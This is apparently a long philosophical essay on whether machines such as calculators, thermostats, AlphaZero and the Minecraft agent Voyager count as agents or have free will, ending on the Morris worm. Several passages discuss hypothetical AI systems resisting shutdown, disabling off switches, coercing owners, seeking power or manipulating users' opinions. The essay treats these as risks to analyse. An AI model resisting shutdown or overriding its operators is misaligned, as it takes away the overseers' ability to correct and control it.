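Whether a machine counts as an agent under this test depends on who is predicting it. Someone who could follow every electron in AlphaGo's hardware could predict its moves without assuming that it is trying to win. That seems to be a problem if the test is meant to help judge danger, since a machine's effects on people do not depend on how observers explain it. But the people who have to control the machine are observers too. If they can predict it only by assuming that it pursues a goal, they would be wise to plan for what something with that goal might do.

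### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They compare two hypotheses about a system whose behaviour someone has recorded. If it is a device, some rule connects its inputs directly to its outputs. If it is an agent, it has a goal and usually takes the best available action for reaching it. Each hypothesis starts with a probability of one half, and Bayes' rule then gives

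P(agent | behaviour) = A ÷ (A + D)

where A is the probability of the recorded behaviour if the system is an agent, and D is its probability if the system is a device. Both are averages over many possible goals or rules. If A is 0.008 and D is 0.002, for example, the system is an agent with probability 0.8.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible goal was to reach one of the balloons. Each possible rule set the triangle's direction based on its last move and what was in the square ahead. There are about 280 trillion such rules, even without randomness.

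When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the probability that it was an agent was about four in a billion. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. When it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, the odds for an agent were nearly 100,000 to 1, even though 36 steps would have been enough, because a simple rule would be unlikely to produce such a route. Following the walls counted strongly as device behaviour, although one could say that the triangle "wants to avoid walls". Random movement was rated 92% likely to be a device, but neither hypothesis explained it well.

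On one run the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The agent hypothesis did much better than the device hypothesis when Orseau and colleagues allowed for agents that occasionally change their goal, but worse when they allowed only for agents with one fixed goal. The moves were the same in both analyses, so the result depends partly on which kinds of agent the observer has thought of.

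The test also does little to show whose goal it is. The experimenter could steer the triangle through any sequence of moves, so when it appeared to be after a balloon, the plan was presumably the experimenter's. The test would also rate a calculator too highly. If an observer included "show the correct sum" among the possible goals, that goal would predict the display about as well as the rule "add the numbers", which would put the calculator level with the thermostat.

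### Whether the system would adapt

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would choose its actions by a different rule if those actions had different effects. They argue that behaviour alone is not enough to identify one. For example, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as a plug made for the purpose, but the rock would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

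In simplified symbols, the main condition is

P(R | do(C = c)) ≠ P(R | do(C = c′))

Here R is the rule by which the system chooses its actions, and C is the way those actions lead to results. The expression do(C = c) means that an experimenter sets C to c, instead of just observing it, and gives the system a chance to learn about the change. The system passes if its rule differs under c and c′.

The second condition is that the difference must disappear if the experimenter cuts the actions off from all their effects. Suppose a calculator shows the wrong digits in damp weather. Its rule changes with its surroundings, but it would change in the same way if the digits had no effect on anything, so the calculator is not responding to their effects.

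Kenton and colleagues illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 if it chooses left. If the experimenter then starts putting the cheese usually on the left, the mouse learns after some trials to choose left, so it passes the test. The mouse would also change sides if the ice became so slippery that the mouse usually went the wrong way.

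The same kind of experiment can show what the mouse wants. If the cheese arrived regardless of where the mouse stood, the mouse would have no reason to care about the ice. The mouse therefore values its position only as a means of getting the cheese, which it values for its own sake.

A calculator fails the test because its rule for producing answers does not depend on what those answers lead to. It shows 7 when someone presses 3 + 4, and it would still show 7 if the display were connected to a hammer that smashes the calculator whenever a 7 appears. The same would be true of a thousand identical calculators wired the same way, or of a single calculator that received a mild shock each time instead.

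A program trained for reward is different because what it learns to do depends on what its moves lead to. If DeepMind had trained AlphaZero with a score of +1 for losing and −1 for winning, the same procedure would have produced a program that played to lose. Samuel's checkers program, with its scoring reversed, would similarly have learned to give its pieces away.

But this is true only while the program is learning, because engineers usually fix its numbers once training is over. If a tournament's organisers then announced that the loser would take the prize, the program would keep winning. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces.

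Some systems can pass this test without retraining. Russell's coffee robot makes a new plan for each situation, so if someone tells it that its off switch has been disconnected, it has no reason to disable the switch. A language-model agent is a less clear case. Its weights stay fixed while it works, but it reads the results of its commands and may choose a different command if it reads that the first one now deletes files. To that extent, it adapts to consequences that its training did not include.

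### The thermostat and its designers

If someone replaces a thermostat's heater with a cooler, the thermostat still turns the cooler on when the room is cold and keeps it on as the room gets colder. A thermostat by itself is therefore not an agent. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have built it to turn the cooler on when the room was warm, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

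By the same reasoning, the calculator passes too. If shopkeepers had needed a machine that always rounded up to the nearest ten, manufacturers would have built one. Counting the creation process therefore doesn't separate calculators from game programs, but it does show who or what did the adapting. People did all of it for the calculator and the thermostat, and they knew what rule they were putting in. For AlphaZero, people chose the game and the scoring, and an automatic procedure found a rule that none of them could have written down.

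A trained program fails the test once its numbers are fixed, but it can still do harm. If training taught a robot to press a certain button before anyone could reach it, the robot will keep pressing the button. Its operators can defeat it by moving the button, but a system that still adapts might look for the new position, which makes it harder to stop.

The causal test can also detect influence that nobody intended. Some critics worry that systems recommending articles or videos push people towards extreme views, because people with extreme views are easier to predict and so easier to get clicks from. Other researchers had proposed rewarding such a system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts from his original opinions, so that the system would gain nothing by changing them. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers usually build these models from records of past clicks.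 If people's opinions had responded differently to the recommendations, the records would be different, and so would the rewards and the recommendations the system learned to make. By the causal test, such a system is influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way, even though its designers tried to prevent this.

The result depends on what the researcher includes in the model. If she leaves out the cheese, the mouse's position will look like its final goal. The procedure also fails when two agents share an objective. For example, Russell recommends robots whose objective is whatever their owners want, and the procedure wrongly counts such a robot and its owner as a single agent. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to future work.

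### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, went back to prediction, but they measure how strongly a system pursues a goal instead of sorting systems into agents and devices. For a single decision, their formula is

MEG = maximum over q of the average of [log q(d | s) − log(1/n)]

where d is the action that the system takes in situation s, and n is the number of actions it could have taken. Each q is a model of how something pursuing the goal would act. There is one for every level of success, from hopeless to perfect, and apart from achieving that level it acts as randomly as possible. (MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, and entropy here is a measure of randomness.) In words, the score is how much better one can predict the system by assuming that it pursues the goal than by guessing at random.

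Suppose a mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting model assigns that move a probability of 80%, so the average logarithm of the probabilities it assigns to the mouse's moves is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random between two directions gives log ½ = −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and one that ignored it would score 0. A mouse that always ran away would also score 0.69, since its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

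A system always scores zero for a goal that it cannot affect, so a calculator is not goal-directed towards tomorrow's weather. But it can score high on other goals. For example, suppose a toy calculator shows one digit from 0 to 9 and is connected to a shop till that charges whatever the display shows. If the goal is for each customer to pay the right amount, the calculator gets the maximum score, log 10 = 2.30, because it always shows the one digit out of ten that achieves this.

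Suppose someone adjusts the till to charge one pound more than the display shows. For 3 + 4, the calculator would have to show 6 for the charge to be correct, but it still shows 7, so every customer overpays. Its score falls to log(10/9) = 0.11, although the calculator has not changed. It had looked goal-directed only because its fixed rule happened to suit the shop. MacDermott and colleagues recognise the general problem and suggest that experiments like those of Kenton and colleagues might separate true goals from spurious ones.

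The tests therefore disagree about all three machines:

| | Does assuming a goal help to predict it? | Does it adapt by itself? | Does it adapt if its creation counts? | Goal-directedness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | No | No | Yes, through its designers | Maximum for correct payment, until someone changes the till |
| Thermostat | About as much as describing the mechanism | No | Yes, through its designers | High for room temperature, until someone changes the heater |
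| Trained game program | Yes, a great deal | Usually not after training | Yes, through training | High for winning |

MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure on a small simulated grid with a goal square, a cliff and a wind that sometimes blew the program towards the edge. As they made the program's moves more random, its score fell towards zero. When they enlarged the goal from one square to a region reaching four squares along each of two sides, the score for reaching it fell, because it was easier to reach by luck. But the score for whichever goal best explained the behaviour stayed high. The program always headed for the nearest goal squares, so its behaviour looked aimed only at those. An observer could easily mistake the goal engineers gave a system for a narrower one.

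They also proved that if a system can affect something distant only through something nearer, it is at least as goal-directed towards the nearer thing, its instrumental goal, as towards the distant one. So a system with a goal for next week must also appear to have one for tomorrow. Someone checking a machine should therefore find evidence of long-term goals early, if she measures the right things.

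It is hard to choose which outcomes to measure a system's goal-directedness towards. Any system that always responds in the same way has the maximum score for producing its own outputs, so measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would reveal little. A system's score may be misleadingly low if it is pursuing something that nobody thought to measure. The calculation also requires trying out different policies in the system's surroundings, which is easy on a small grid but may be impractical for systems that act on the internet.

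### Johnson and Verdicchio on the people behind the machine

Technology ethicist Deborah Johnson and computer scientist Mario Verdicchio argue that calling machines autonomous misleads the public. They say engineers call a program autonomous if what it does depends on conditions it meets while running, without human intervention. A program that prints the first hundred prime numbers also runs unsupervised, but its author fixed every step in advance. A program that buys shares based on current market data is more autonomous, and harder to predict, because nobody has all the data beforehand. But when other people hear "autonomous", they think of free will and a machine with its own interests.

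Johnson and Verdicchio also criticize what they call sociotechnical blindness, in which people describe AI systems as if nobody had decided to build them, chosen their parts and put them to use. One example they dispute is Omohundro's chess-playing robot, which kills someone who tries to unplug it. They reply that a chess program can only make moves on a board. To kill anyone, it would need sensors, an arm or a gun, and software to control them, and someone would have to supply all of these.

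They are right that a machine can do only what its equipment allows, but equipment often has more than one use. The arm a robot needs to carry coffee can also reach an off switch. They also concede that a robot could acquire the instruction to pull a trigger through machine learning, without any programmer writing it or knowing about it. They point out that a Microsoft chatbot learned racial slurs from Twitter users but did not learn to use internet banking. The chatbot had no means of banking online, but a language-model agent with a web browser and its user's passwords does.

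Johnson and Verdicchio's argument about responsibility is stronger. In their example, a robot dog learns to save its battery by galloping, and then runs into a child. The philosopher who invented the example thought that nobody could fairly be blamed, because nobody could have foreseen the accident. Johnson and Verdicchio blame the designers, who gave the dog the ability to gallop and the goal of saving power, and should also have given it the goal of avoiding obstacles. That seems fair, and it fits with Kenton and colleagues' treatment of the thermostat, which also considers the designers. But even if the designers are to blame, the dog is still a machine that does harm by pursuing an objective.

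### Agency in degrees

Many researchers avoid a yes-or-no answer. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) traces the idea of a spectrum of agency in AI to Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, who in 1995 distinguished a weak notion of agency from a stronger one. The weak notion covers systems that operate autonomously, interact with other agents, respond to their surroundings and take the initiative to pursue a goal. The stronger notion adds human-like properties such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. Even then, they complained that nobody could produce a definition everyone accepted.

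Joyce Chai, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, and Peter Railton, a philosopher there, doubt that a single scale is enough. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper that they updated in July 2026, list seven capacities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

1. Representing its surroundings, its own state and the actions open to it
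2. Having goals and directing its resources towards them
3. Estimating how well each action would serve those goals
4. Choosing and starting an action on that basis
5. Planning a sequence of actions and monitoring its progress
6. Learning from the difference between what it expected and what happened
7. Doing all this more or less without outside control

A calculator holds numbers in memory and runs without help once someone has pressed the keys, but it has almost none of the other features on the list. Its independence means little because it makes no plans or choices. A thermostat also detects the temperature and compares it with a setting. AlphaZero represents the board, estimates the value of its moves, searches ahead and, during training, learns from the results. Chai and Railton are willing to call a robot vacuum cleaner a modest kind of agent if it maps a room and decides when to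 clean. They would not usually call a program that recognises handwritten digits an agent, because it takes no action beyond giving its answer.

This approach makes the calculator claim easier to assess than a single definition of agency would. A calculator and a language-model agent are both machines running programs, but they differ on nearly every item. The profile doesn't measure danger directly, though. AlphaZero ranks well above the vacuum cleaner in planning, but it can only play board games, whereas the vacuum cleaner can trip someone on the stairs. Policy proposals that sort systems into a few levels of autonomy also have to consider what a system can affect. Nothing on the list requires free will, which some philosophers treat as a further condition.

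Chai and Railton also consider the old objection that a machine can yield only what people have put into it increasingly out of date. They cite AlphaZero, which its developers believe improved as they removed human input. People still supply most AI systems' final goals, and the systems form only sub-goals and plans. Chai and Railton note that the general idea of agency doesn't require this, because people and other animals change their final goals too.

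They agree with Johnson and Verdicchio that the greatest threat for now may come from the way people design, train and misuse AI systems. But they don't conclude that the systems should always obey, because a machine that obeyed its user completely would also obey a malicious one. They compare AI agents to children, who have to learn to judge situations for themselves because no adult can always be there. By the age of three or four, children start to resist requests they think are harmful or unfair. By this argument, some independence could make a machine safer.

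Chai and Railton themselves point out a weakness in the comparison. Evolution has given children a tendency to care about other people, and AI systems have been through nothing similar. A child who refuses an adult's request usually has some grasp of fairness. An AI agent that refuses may be acting on a sound principle or on a mistake in its training. Its operators may not be able to tell which, because they understand it much less well than parents understand a child.

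## Voyager in Minecraft: whether an AI agent can have free will

In 2025 Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher at Aalto University in Finland, argued that some AI agents already have free will. His main example was Voyager, a language-model agent that plays the video game Minecraft. The game sets no final goal. Players gather materials, make tools from them and use the tools to get better materials, usually progressing from wood to stone, iron and diamond.

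### How Voyager worked

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built the Voyager agent around the language model GPT-4, without training the model further. Ordinary software described the state of the game to the model in words and ran the short programs that the model wrote in reply.

Voyager began each cycle by prompting GPT-4 for a new task. The prompt included an ultimate goal, "to discover as many diverse things as possible", and an instruction that the next task should not be too hard. It also listed what the agent was carrying, what was nearby, how hungry it was, and which tasks it had completed or failed. GPT-4 then proposed a task that suited the situation. In a desert, for instance, a sensible task would be to collect sand and cactus before looking for iron.

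GPT-4 next wrote a program to carry out the task, and the software ran it and reported what happened. One program tried to make an acacia axe, which does not exist in Minecraft, and after an error message GPT-4 rewrote it to make a wooden axe. A second copy of GPT-4 judged whether the task was complete. After four failed attempts, the agent moved on to another task. The software stored working programs in a library, with descriptions that it used to find the five most relevant programs for each later task.

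In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager obtained 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other language-model agents that Wang and colleagues tried. It was the only one to make diamond tools, though in just one run out of three. When random tasks replaced the ones GPT-4 proposed, the number of items fell by 93%, partly because some tasks are too hard if attempted out of order. Voyager also did better with its own tasks than with a list that people had written for it.

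Voyager set its own tasks, but every task served a final goal that its developers had written into the prompt. It had a good deal of autonomy in how it pursued that goal, including the ability to form instrumental goals, but none in choosing the goal itself.

### Martela's argument

Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, describes agents like Voyager as creating their own goals, breaking them into plans and refining their tactics in response to feedback. Voyager does this with its tasks, but not with its final goal. He concludes that such agents have "functional free will". In ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, he explains that something has functional free will if we can understand its behaviour only by assuming that it makes free choices. He distinguishes this from "physical" free will, which concerns the underlying processes, and does not claim that the agents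 are conscious.

His second example is Spitenik, a fictional assassin drone with the cognitive abilities of today's unmanned aircraft. The Debrief's *Does 'Minecraft' Have Free Will?* quotes him as writing that the "best (and only viable)" explanation of both systems assumes that they have goals, face alternatives and act on their intentions.

"Only viable" seems too strong for Voyager. Its developers explain much of its behaviour by its prompt, its library and its cycle of attempts, and they removed parts one at a time to see what each contributed. But they don't explain what happens inside GPT-4. Assuming that the model is looking for something new and achievable helps a great deal in predicting which task it will propose. Spitenik is a fictional drone that does whatever its author describes, so it adds little evidence.

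Martela thinks the conclusion affects who is to blame for harm. *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Aalto University's announcement of his study, suggests that moral responsibility may move from the developer to the AI agent itself. Martela was more cautious when he spoke to ZME Science. If a dog attacks a child, he said, people blame the dog and try to train it, but the owner is still responsible. In the same way, a drone's developer "still carries the main responsibility". The dog comparison is easier to defend than the university's suggestion because the developer, unlike the drone, can pay compensation and change the design.

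### List's three conditions

Martela draws on the work of Christian List, a philosopher at LMU Munich. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes that anything has free will if it meets three conditions:

1. Intentional agency: it acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. Alternative possibilities: there are different things it could do.
3. Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

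Courts already make similar distinctions. Someone who plans a crime normally meets all three conditions, while a sleepwalker who hurts somebody does not. Judges don't ask whether the criminal could have broken the laws of nature or had chosen his own character.

Some philosophers, including Dennett in some of his work, drop the second condition. Their standard example is Martin Luther, who refused to renounce his criticism of the Catholic Church and reportedly said that he could not do otherwise. People still regard his refusal as free. List replies that Luther did have an alternative, because he could have renounced his criticism, though only by abandoning his values.

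List defines control by two counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if things had been different:

1. If the agent did not have the intention, it would not perform the action.
2. If the agent had the intention in other, similar circumstances, it would perform the action.

Suppose a committee member raises her arm to vote yes. Without the intention to vote yes, she would have kept her arm down. With the same intention at a similar meeting, she would have raised it. But if a few of her brain cells had fired differently, she would probably still have intended to vote yes and raised her arm, so her vote probably didn't depend on the exact pattern of activity in her brain. List concludes that the intention explains the vote better than the exact brain state does, even though the brain produces both. For an AI system, he asks whether its goals and its representations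 of the world explain its actions better than the low-level steps of its program do.

### Alternatives in a deterministic program

The second condition looks impossible for a computer to meet if its program allows only one next step. List answers that the same system can be deterministic at one level of description and not at another. A simplified version of Voyager shows how. Suppose the computer can be in either of two exact states, 1 or 2, and both fit the description "hungry, with three logs". From state 1 the agent always makes a table, and from state 2 it always hunts a pig:

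P(table | state 1) = 1

P(table | state 2) = 0

If the two states are equally common, then

P(table | hungry, with three logs) = ½

Someone who knows only that the agent is hungry and has three logs has to allow for both actions, even if someone who knows the exact state can rule one out. List argues that free will belongs at the less detailed level, where people talk about goals and choices, and that the underlying circuit activity doesn't remove the alternatives there.

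This kind of openness is easy to find, though. The description "someone pressed 3, plus and one other digit" leaves ten possible answers open on a pocket calculator, and nobody would say that the calculator chooses among them. List can exclude the calculator because he counts alternatives only where the best explanation treats the system as choosing. But then the second condition adds little to the first, as he more or less accepts when he argues that anyone who explains behaviour by an agent's goals has already assumed that the agent had options.

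### Applying the conditions to Voyager and a calculator

It is reasonable to credit Voyager with intentional agency, because it has a goal in its prompt, it keeps a record of its situation, and its tasks fit both. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, by van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, proposes a threshold for agency under which a system's history, adaptable repertoire and surroundings must always influence its actions and goals, and be influenced by them in turn. Voyager's tasks fit this description well, since each new program enlarges the library that later tasks draw on, but its final goal doesn't fit because nothing that happens in the game changes it.

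Voyager also had alternatives in List's sense, because Minecraft lets a player do almost anything at any time and GPT-4 had to propose one task out of many. Randomness contributed little to this, because Wang and colleagues set GPT-4 to choose its most likely wording except when proposing tasks, where they allowed a little variation.

The experiments are relevant to control. If the current task were to fight a zombie, Voyager would not run its program for making a stone shovel, so the first counterfactual holds. Wang and colleagues tested something like the second by emptying Voyager's inventory, putting it in a new world and giving it four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass. It completed each task in all three attempts, which shows that a given task reliably led to the matching action in different surroundings. The developers' prompt also made a difference to everything Voyager did,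 but List's conditions allow this because they do not require an agent to originate its own goals.

The calculator fails the first condition because attributing a desire to be right to it doesn't help explain what it displays. It fails the second because it doesn't compare possible answers. The third condition, control, is less clear. Whenever the number stored in the calculator's memory is 7, the display shows 7, and if the stored number had not been 7, the display would not have shown 7. The stored number therefore passes both counterfactual tests, and the calculator lacks control only because a stored number is not an intention. The verdict in List's framework thus depends mostly on what counts as a belief or a goal.

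List says his paper offers a framework for deciding whether AI systems have free will, but he does not claim that Voyager or any other current system does. Martela, by contrast, argues that agents built on language models already qualify. List also rejects the phrase "functional free will" because it may suggest a lesser kind. In his view, all free will is functional, because it is always a matter of how agents choose rather than of physics.

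### Indeterminism, unpredictability and inner states

A libertarian about free will would say that what List describes isn't free will. If the computer is in state 1, the agent will make a table, and the "possibility" of hunting a pig reflects only the observer's ignorance. List can reply that the same is true of people if physics determines what their brains do, and that almost 60% of professional philosophers in a recent survey thought free will and determinism were compatible. A libertarian who thinks human choices are undetermined can consistently say that people have free will and Voyager doesn't, but she needs evidence that brains are undetermined in a way that gives people control rather than just adding randomness.

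Others connect free will with unpredictability. *Free will as structured unpredictability* defines it as a capacity for choice "beyond deterministic prediction" that still makes ethical, cultural or creative sense. Randomness alone does not meet this definition, so increasing the random variation in Voyager's tasks would not be enough. List points out that his friends can predict he will order a soft drink, because he dislikes alcohol, but he still chooses it. This seems right, because if free will required unpredictability, a reliable person would be less free than an erratic one.

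A third group thinks free will requires special inner states. List cites the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who allow that machines can be agents but reserve free will for beings with internal states that only humans "and perhaps super-human beings" enjoy. The Spanish volunteers who were reluctant to say that a self-driving car acted freely may have had something similar in mind. Consciousness is the obvious candidate, but List treats it as a separate question. A being could in principle choose and control its actions without feeling anything, or have experiences without controlling anything. But List acknowledges that some philosophers think only conscious beings can have real goals, and they would deny that any unconscious machine meets his first condition.

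### Free-will sceptics

Some writers, such as Sam Harris and Robert Sapolsky, argue that even people lack free will, because physical causes outside their control fix everything they do. List replies that economics, political science and the law all explain people's behaviour by the choices they make, and that abandoning free will would mean replacing these explanations with something like the physics of heat. This may exaggerate what would be lost, because a sceptic can still say that a voter compared two parties and preferred one, while denying that she deserves praise or blame for it.

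If free will sceptics are right, Voyager and its developers both lack free will, so the differences between machines and people have to be described in some other way.

### Whether language models have beliefs

A language model may give different answers to the same question when someone rewords it, so critics doubt that it has stable beliefs. Without beliefs, an agent built on the model would fail List's first condition. List cites an argument by the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann that training a model to predict text could produce beliefs as a by-product, because representing the world accurately helps with prediction. They regard whether models have beliefs as a largely empirical question. Some evidence comes from Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found parts of language models whose activity tracks the locations of places and the dates of events.

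Voyager is a slightly easier case than a chatbot, because much of what it "knows" is stored outside the model, in its inventory, its record of tasks and its library, and does not change when someone rewords a question. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4 tended to use cobblestone as fuel, which does not work in Minecraft. Someone who assumed that the model believed cobblestone burns would have predicted this error. But the model also sometimes proposed making a copper sword, which does not exist in the game, and when a mistake is only occasional, it is hard to tell whether it reflects a false belief or a random error.

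### Whether the conditions admit too much

List does not call a chess computer free, even if it scores every legal move and plays the best one. It seems to choose among alternatives, but one could equally describe it as following a fixed rule from each position to the next. He says the same of a thermostat, and he thinks we should infer free will only when an explanation in terms of choice is "clearly superior".

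This works well for the thermostat. It is less convincing for chess, because nobody could write out the fixed rule position by position. In practice the rule has to be "play the move with the highest score", and List admits in a footnote that a rule which depends on the score may not eliminate the choice. A trained program such as AlphaGo is even harder to exclude, because we can predict its play much more briefly from its goal than from any mechanical description. List allows free will to come in degrees, so he could say that such programs have a very narrow kind.

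In a draft of the same paper, List (2024) set a stricter standard, requiring that it be "explanatorily indispensable" to view the system as an agent that chooses. The final version requires only good explanatory reasons for that view, a standard Voyager meets more easily. *Interrogating artificial agency* argues that judging whether a system is an agent requires looking at how it is built as well as how it behaves. This is a useful check on both versions, since a system may seem to require an explanation in terms of goals only because nobody has examined it closely.

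The philosopher Sven Nyholm objects that AI systems act only when people start them, and that it is therefore more accurate to say people and machines act together. List compares such a system to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for part of the time. Voyager spent very little time dormant, because each finished task triggered a request for the next one.

*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that List conflates functional autonomy with something more demanding. It draws on Robert Kane's problem of origination, which is roughly whether an agent is the ultimate source of its own purposes. Voyager clearly isn't, since someone else wrote its purpose into its prompt. People don't choose their first desires either, but they can sometimes reconsider them, whereas Voyager could not rewrite its prompt. This criticism matters more for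 moral responsibility than for List's argument, since he says that free will is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, and that great apes probably have free will without being morally responsible.

### McCarthy's free will for robots

John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, defended free will for machines long before language-model agents existed. In *Free Will - Even for Robots*, McCarthy (2000) argued that useful robots would need free will and that engineers would have to design it in. He thought it came in degrees, with none in a car, a little in a chess program because it considers alternatives, and a lot in a human.

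McCarthy distinguished what an agent can do from what it knows it can do. To find out what a machine can do, one replaces its outputs with signals of one's choosing and sees what results are possible. In a simplified version of his example, a machine sends a number to a counter that starts at 0 and never goes down. The machine's rule makes it send a 2, so the counter jumps to 2 and will never show 1. If the machine had sent a 1, the counter would have shown 1. In McCarthy's sense, the machine can make the counter show 1, but it won't. This sense of "can" applies even though every part of the system is deterministic.

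By this definition, a calculator can show 8 for 3 + 4, since nothing outside it prevents this. It has no free will because it never considers showing 8. McCarthy also pointed out that East Germany deprived its citizens of choices in this practical sense, but not of the kind of free will some people hope to base on quantum mechanics or chaos theory.

His second requirement is knowledge of one's options, so a robot needs some way to represent "I can, but I won't". *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (McCarthy, 2005) explains the feeling of freedom in a similar way. A deterministic mechanism makes the choice, but it uses a theory in which several actions are open. McCarthy finds the alternatives in the agent's own calculation, rather than in an observer's best explanation of the agent, as List does.

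The two accounts can rank machines differently. A chess program lists its moves and scores each one, so it plainly considers alternatives, but List denies that it has free will. Voyager's software prompted GPT-4 for only one task at a time, and it is hard to establish whether the model compared several before answering. But Voyager's record of completed and failed tasks gave it some knowledge of what it could do, which McCarthy thought the chess programs of his day largely lacked. McCarthy's account is more useful to an engineer than List's because it specifies what to build, but less useful to a court because he deliberately left out praise and blame.

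### Hooker and Kim's argument that an autonomous machine would be ethical

John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim, of Carnegie Mellon University, do not claim that anyone can or should build autonomous machines. They argue that if engineers do move in that direction, true autonomy would make the machines ethical. Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, distinguish autonomy from mere independence of human control. An independent care robot might put its owner's cat in the microwave to make dinner. A truly autonomous one, they argue, would not, for the following reasons:

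1. An action is autonomous only if the agent's reasons can explain it.
2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are simply conditions that reasons must meet to be coherent.
4. Therefore an autonomous action cannot be unethical.

The third step comes from Kant. If a reason justifies an action for me, it must justify the same action for anyone to whom it applies. If everyone lied whenever it was convenient, nobody would believe the lies and mine would fail, so my reason for lying undermines itself. The rule does allow some lies. The office workers who told the Nazi police that they did not know where Anne Frank's family was hiding wanted to keep the hiding place secret, and they could have done so even if everyone in their position had lied and the police had believed none of them. Hooker and Kim similarly argue that an autonomous agent must respect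 the plans of other agents.

The argument is attractive because it applies to any reasoning agent and does not depend on human feelings. But its second and third steps are hard to accept together. If a thief stole because he wanted money and thought nobody was watching, those reasons explain his theft well, and detectives rely on such explanations. It is also unclear how anyone could be to blame for unethical behaviour if it is never really action. Hooker and Kim say they cannot fully defend the theory of action behind the argument, and invite readers to see what follows from accepting it.

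Hooker and Kim also concede that they offer no engineering solution. They think a neural network's output causes a robot's behaviour but is not a reason for it, so an autonomous robot would have to produce reasons that people could test. Voyager's prompts asked GPT-4 to reason before it wrote a program, but the reasons a model writes may not be what produced its choice. A designer can also make a bad reason look acceptable by stating it narrowly. Hooker and Kim give the example of an ambulance instructed to use its siren for non-emergency trips between particular places at particular times. Each instruction might pass the test, because it would apply too rarely for other drivers to start ignoring sirens, but a general policy of using the siren for non-emergency trips would fail.

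Another difficulty is that a robot might resist being switched off. Hooker and Kim forbid interfering with the owner's plans, which rules out disabling the off switch. But they permit coercion that prevents only unethical behaviour, such as a robot grabbing its owner's arm to stop a theft. A robot that wrongly concluded that its owner was about to switch it off for an unethical reason might then judge that it was entitled to stop him. Hooker and Kim could deny that such a robot was truly autonomous, because its reasoning would be defective, but the owner would still be unable to switch it off.

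### Free will and the capacity for harm

Causing harm doesn't require free will, either in List's sense, as his own sleepwalker example shows, or in the libertarians' stronger sense. If free-will sceptics are right, every murderer has acted without free will, and learning this would not make anyone safer. On Hooker and Kim's account, a machine that acts unethically lacks true autonomy by definition, so the machines to worry about are those that lack autonomy.

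Free will isn't enough to make an AI system dangerous either. Even if Martela is right about Voyager, it could damage only a simulated landscape. Its library included a program for fighting zombies with a sword, which is harmless in Minecraft but could be dangerous in a robot with a real sword. Wang and colleagues call the game a safe environment and say that people would have to add safety constraints before using the method in physical robots. A robot would need those constraints whether or not it had free will.

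However, some of the abilities that philosophers include in free will do affect how dangerous a machine is. Like the coffee robot, a machine that compares ways of reaching its goal may find one that gets around a safeguard. McCarthy wanted robots to go further, and suggested that a robot might conclude that it had too few options in some situation and make sure it had more the next time. This would often make the robot more useful, but it is close to what Turner and colleagues call seeking power. Such a robot might also try to avoid being switched off, since that would leave it with very few options.

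## A computer worm, a trading program and autonomous weapons: harm without a will

List's sleepwalker hurts somebody without choosing to, and some machines have done damage in a similar way. We can use their records to test the premise that a machine does harm on its own account only if it has a will or goals of its own. Two of the best-documented cases are a program that spread across the early internet in 1988 and one that traded shares in 2012. Neither could learn, and nobody has suggested that either had a will.

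### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. According to the US General Accounting Office, which audits government for Congress, a worm spreads on its own, while a virus in the narrow sense needs a person to help it spread, usually unwittingly. The computer scientist Spafford, in *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, called Morris's worm the first major network-wide attack on computer systems.

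According to the security company Radware, Morris said he wanted to gauge the size of the network. The appeals court that later upheld his conviction said he wanted to show how poor the network's security was. Either way, he meant the worm to use little computing time and go unnoticed.

Morris's mistake was in the worm's rule for avoiding duplicates. Before copying itself to a computer, the worm checked whether a copy was already running there. An administrator could have blocked it with a program that falsely signaled that a copy was running, so Morris had the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven. He underestimated how often it would reach computers it had already infected. The chance that an infected computer still has only one copy after n further attempts is (6/7)ⁿ, or about 21% after ten attempts. After 70 attempts, it would have about ten extra copies. The copies accumulated until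 many computers became extremely slow or stopped.

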